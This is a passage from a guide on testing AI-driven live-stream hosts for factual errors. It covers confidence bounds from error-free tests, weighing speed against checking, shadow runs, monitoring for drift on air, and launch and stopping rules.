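A test without errors also only puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error-free test of that size shows that the rate is probably below about 1%. For *n* answers without an error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. At a 1% error rate, 8,600 answers, the higher count for AI Anno, would include about 86 false ones, or about five a day.

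Small tests are common. *Muslim* (2026), which presents an Arabic voice assistant for questions about Islam, reports that its search succeeded on all 30 test questions. A search that fails on almost 10% of questions could still produce that result. Asking 100 questions three times each is less informative than asking 300 different questions, because a system that fails on a question once tends to fail on it again.

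If the test does find errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the true error rate. Six errors in 300 is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

As in the voice audit, the overall score depends on the mix of questions, and half of this test set is deliberately hard. The tester should report a score for each group of questions, then weight those scores by how often each group occurs in the chat.

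### Choosing between a faster and a safer configuration

Suppose a campaign's host answers questions about voting, merchandise and the songs it plays between answers. The builder has two configurations, and tests predict these results for every 10,000 questions:

| | Faster | Better checked |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first audio | 2 s | 6 s |
| 95th percentile | 4 s | 11 s |
| Sound answers withheld | 300 | 900 |
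| Wrong song titles | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong prices | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong polling dates | 5 | 1 |

The better-checked version gives 101 false answers, a quarter fewer than the faster version's 135. But a wrong polling date can keep someone from voting, which is worse than the annoyance of a wrong song title. If the campaign counts a wrong price as 20 wrong song titles and a wrong polling date as 1,000, the faster version does as much harm as 5,700 wrong song titles, and the better-checked version as much as 1,290.

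The better-checked version also withholds 600 more sound answers. It is still the better choice unless withholding a sound answer is worse than giving about seven wrong song titles (4,410 ÷ 600). If a wrong polling date counts as only 100 wrong song titles, that figure falls to 1.35 and the choice is close. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the operator should set them before the test and publish them. On a channel that discusses only music, the better-checked version would prevent ten wrong titles but withhold hundreds of good answers, so the faster version would clearly be the better choice.

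A general test can't measure the polling-date errors. If 2% of questions concern polling dates, a set of 600 contains about 12, and both versions would probably answer all of them correctly. With 300 questions about polling dates, the faster version would make seven or eight errors on average, and the better-checked version would make one or two. High-stakes subjects therefore need their own test sets.

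### Releasing early with a label

Some operators will want to launch with weak checks and an on-screen warning that the host may be wrong. A real audience asks questions that testers don't think of, so an early release reveals faults sooner. Strong checks are certain to delay every reply and block some good answers, while their benefit is uncertain. Many viewers would otherwise ask a chatbot that also makes mistakes. If the host only chats about games and music, 86 errors in 8,600 answers may do negligible harm.

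One argument against an early release is that listeners couldn't tell from the *Washington Post*'s beta label which quotations were false. An early release is also unfair, because the operator learns from errors that affect an audience that never agreed to take part in a test.

The operator can also learn most of the same things without exposing viewers to false answers. In a shadow run, the software receives the channel's real chat for a week and drafts, checks and records its answers, but nobody hears them. This tests the software under real questions, load and attacks. It can't show how viewers respond to the host, and pranksters won't try as hard when their messages get no response.

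After a shadow run, there is a reasonable case for releasing an entertainment host early if it declines questions about health, money, voting and named people. The case is weak for a shop or a campaign, because their viewers act on what they hear. A label is worth having either way, but it shouldn't change the launch criteria.

### Testing while on air

A host that passes its tests one month may fail them the next. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that models vary from run to run, draw on web content that changes, and run inside software that companies change without notice. Their system, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion that disappeared a week later, which a monthly test could easily have missed.

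A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied this method to the 2026 midterms in its LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard. Every few days, the team asks several AI systems the same set of questions, on subjects from election certification to predicted results (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). It also varies the user's location, party and identity to see whether the answers change.

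*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has a design that is useful for operators. The researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for nearly four months. Some questions had answers that shouldn't change, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, while others depended on the campaign. If answers to the stable questions shift, the model has probably changed, but if only the other answers shift, the cause may be the news. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no announced update.

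The study cost $33,482 on top of research credits. Testing a live host would involve only one system and perhaps 100 questions, so a daily run would be cheap. As in the study, the operator can divide the questions into those about facts that never change and those about facts that the index should have updated. A changed answer may still be correct, so a person has to grade it.

If the host remembers regular viewers, the test should include accounts that have talked to it before. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a field test with 160 ChatGPT users in which turning memory on moved answers slightly towards the user's own party.

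Someone should also grade a random sample of each day's answers, because fixed questions won't show what viewers are hearing. Suppose the sample is 50 answers and three false ones trigger an investigation. At a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance on about one day in 70. If the rate rose to 10%, it would happen on nearly nine days out of ten, but at 5% it would happen on fewer than half of days. A grader should also check every high-stakes answer, including those outside the sample.

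A rising abstention rate gives a faster warning, because software can count abstentions without a grader. It often means the index has failed to update or the checker is overloaded. On a host that takes 19 questions an hour and normally abstains on 10%, an alert at six abstentions in an hour would go off by chance about once every five days. A sudden fall deserves an alert too, since the checker may have stopped working.

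The operator should run the full test again after any change to the model, instructions, checker or voice. After a routine change to the index, it can run only the fixed daily questions and any that depend on the changed passages. Ordinary software tests don't replace this testing. The Arabic assistant's developers run more than 1,000 automated tests before they upload new code, but those check the program's parts, and only people can tell whether the answers are true.

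The shop could write its launch and stopping rules in one table:

| Measure | Launch only if | On air, act if |
|---|---|---|
| False high-stakes answers | None in 300 | One reaches the audience |
| Other false answers | At most one in 300 | Three in a daily sample of 50 |
| Sound answers withheld | Under 15% | Abstentions reach six in an hour |
| 95th percentile of time to first audio | Under 10 s at twice the peak load | Over 15 s for ten minutes |
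| Time to correction | Under 3 minutes in every drill | The editor on call doesn't respond |

Some breaches call for limiting what the host says rather than ending the show. After one wrong price, the host can stop discussing prices until an editor finds the cause. If the checker is slow, the host can use prepared answers. The operator should stop the broadcast if the host repeats a falsehood that has been corrected, if the log or the stop button fails, or if nobody can explain why errors are rising. The editor who can order corrections should also have the authority to stop the show, and it should restart only after the system passes a test on the questions that exposed the fault.
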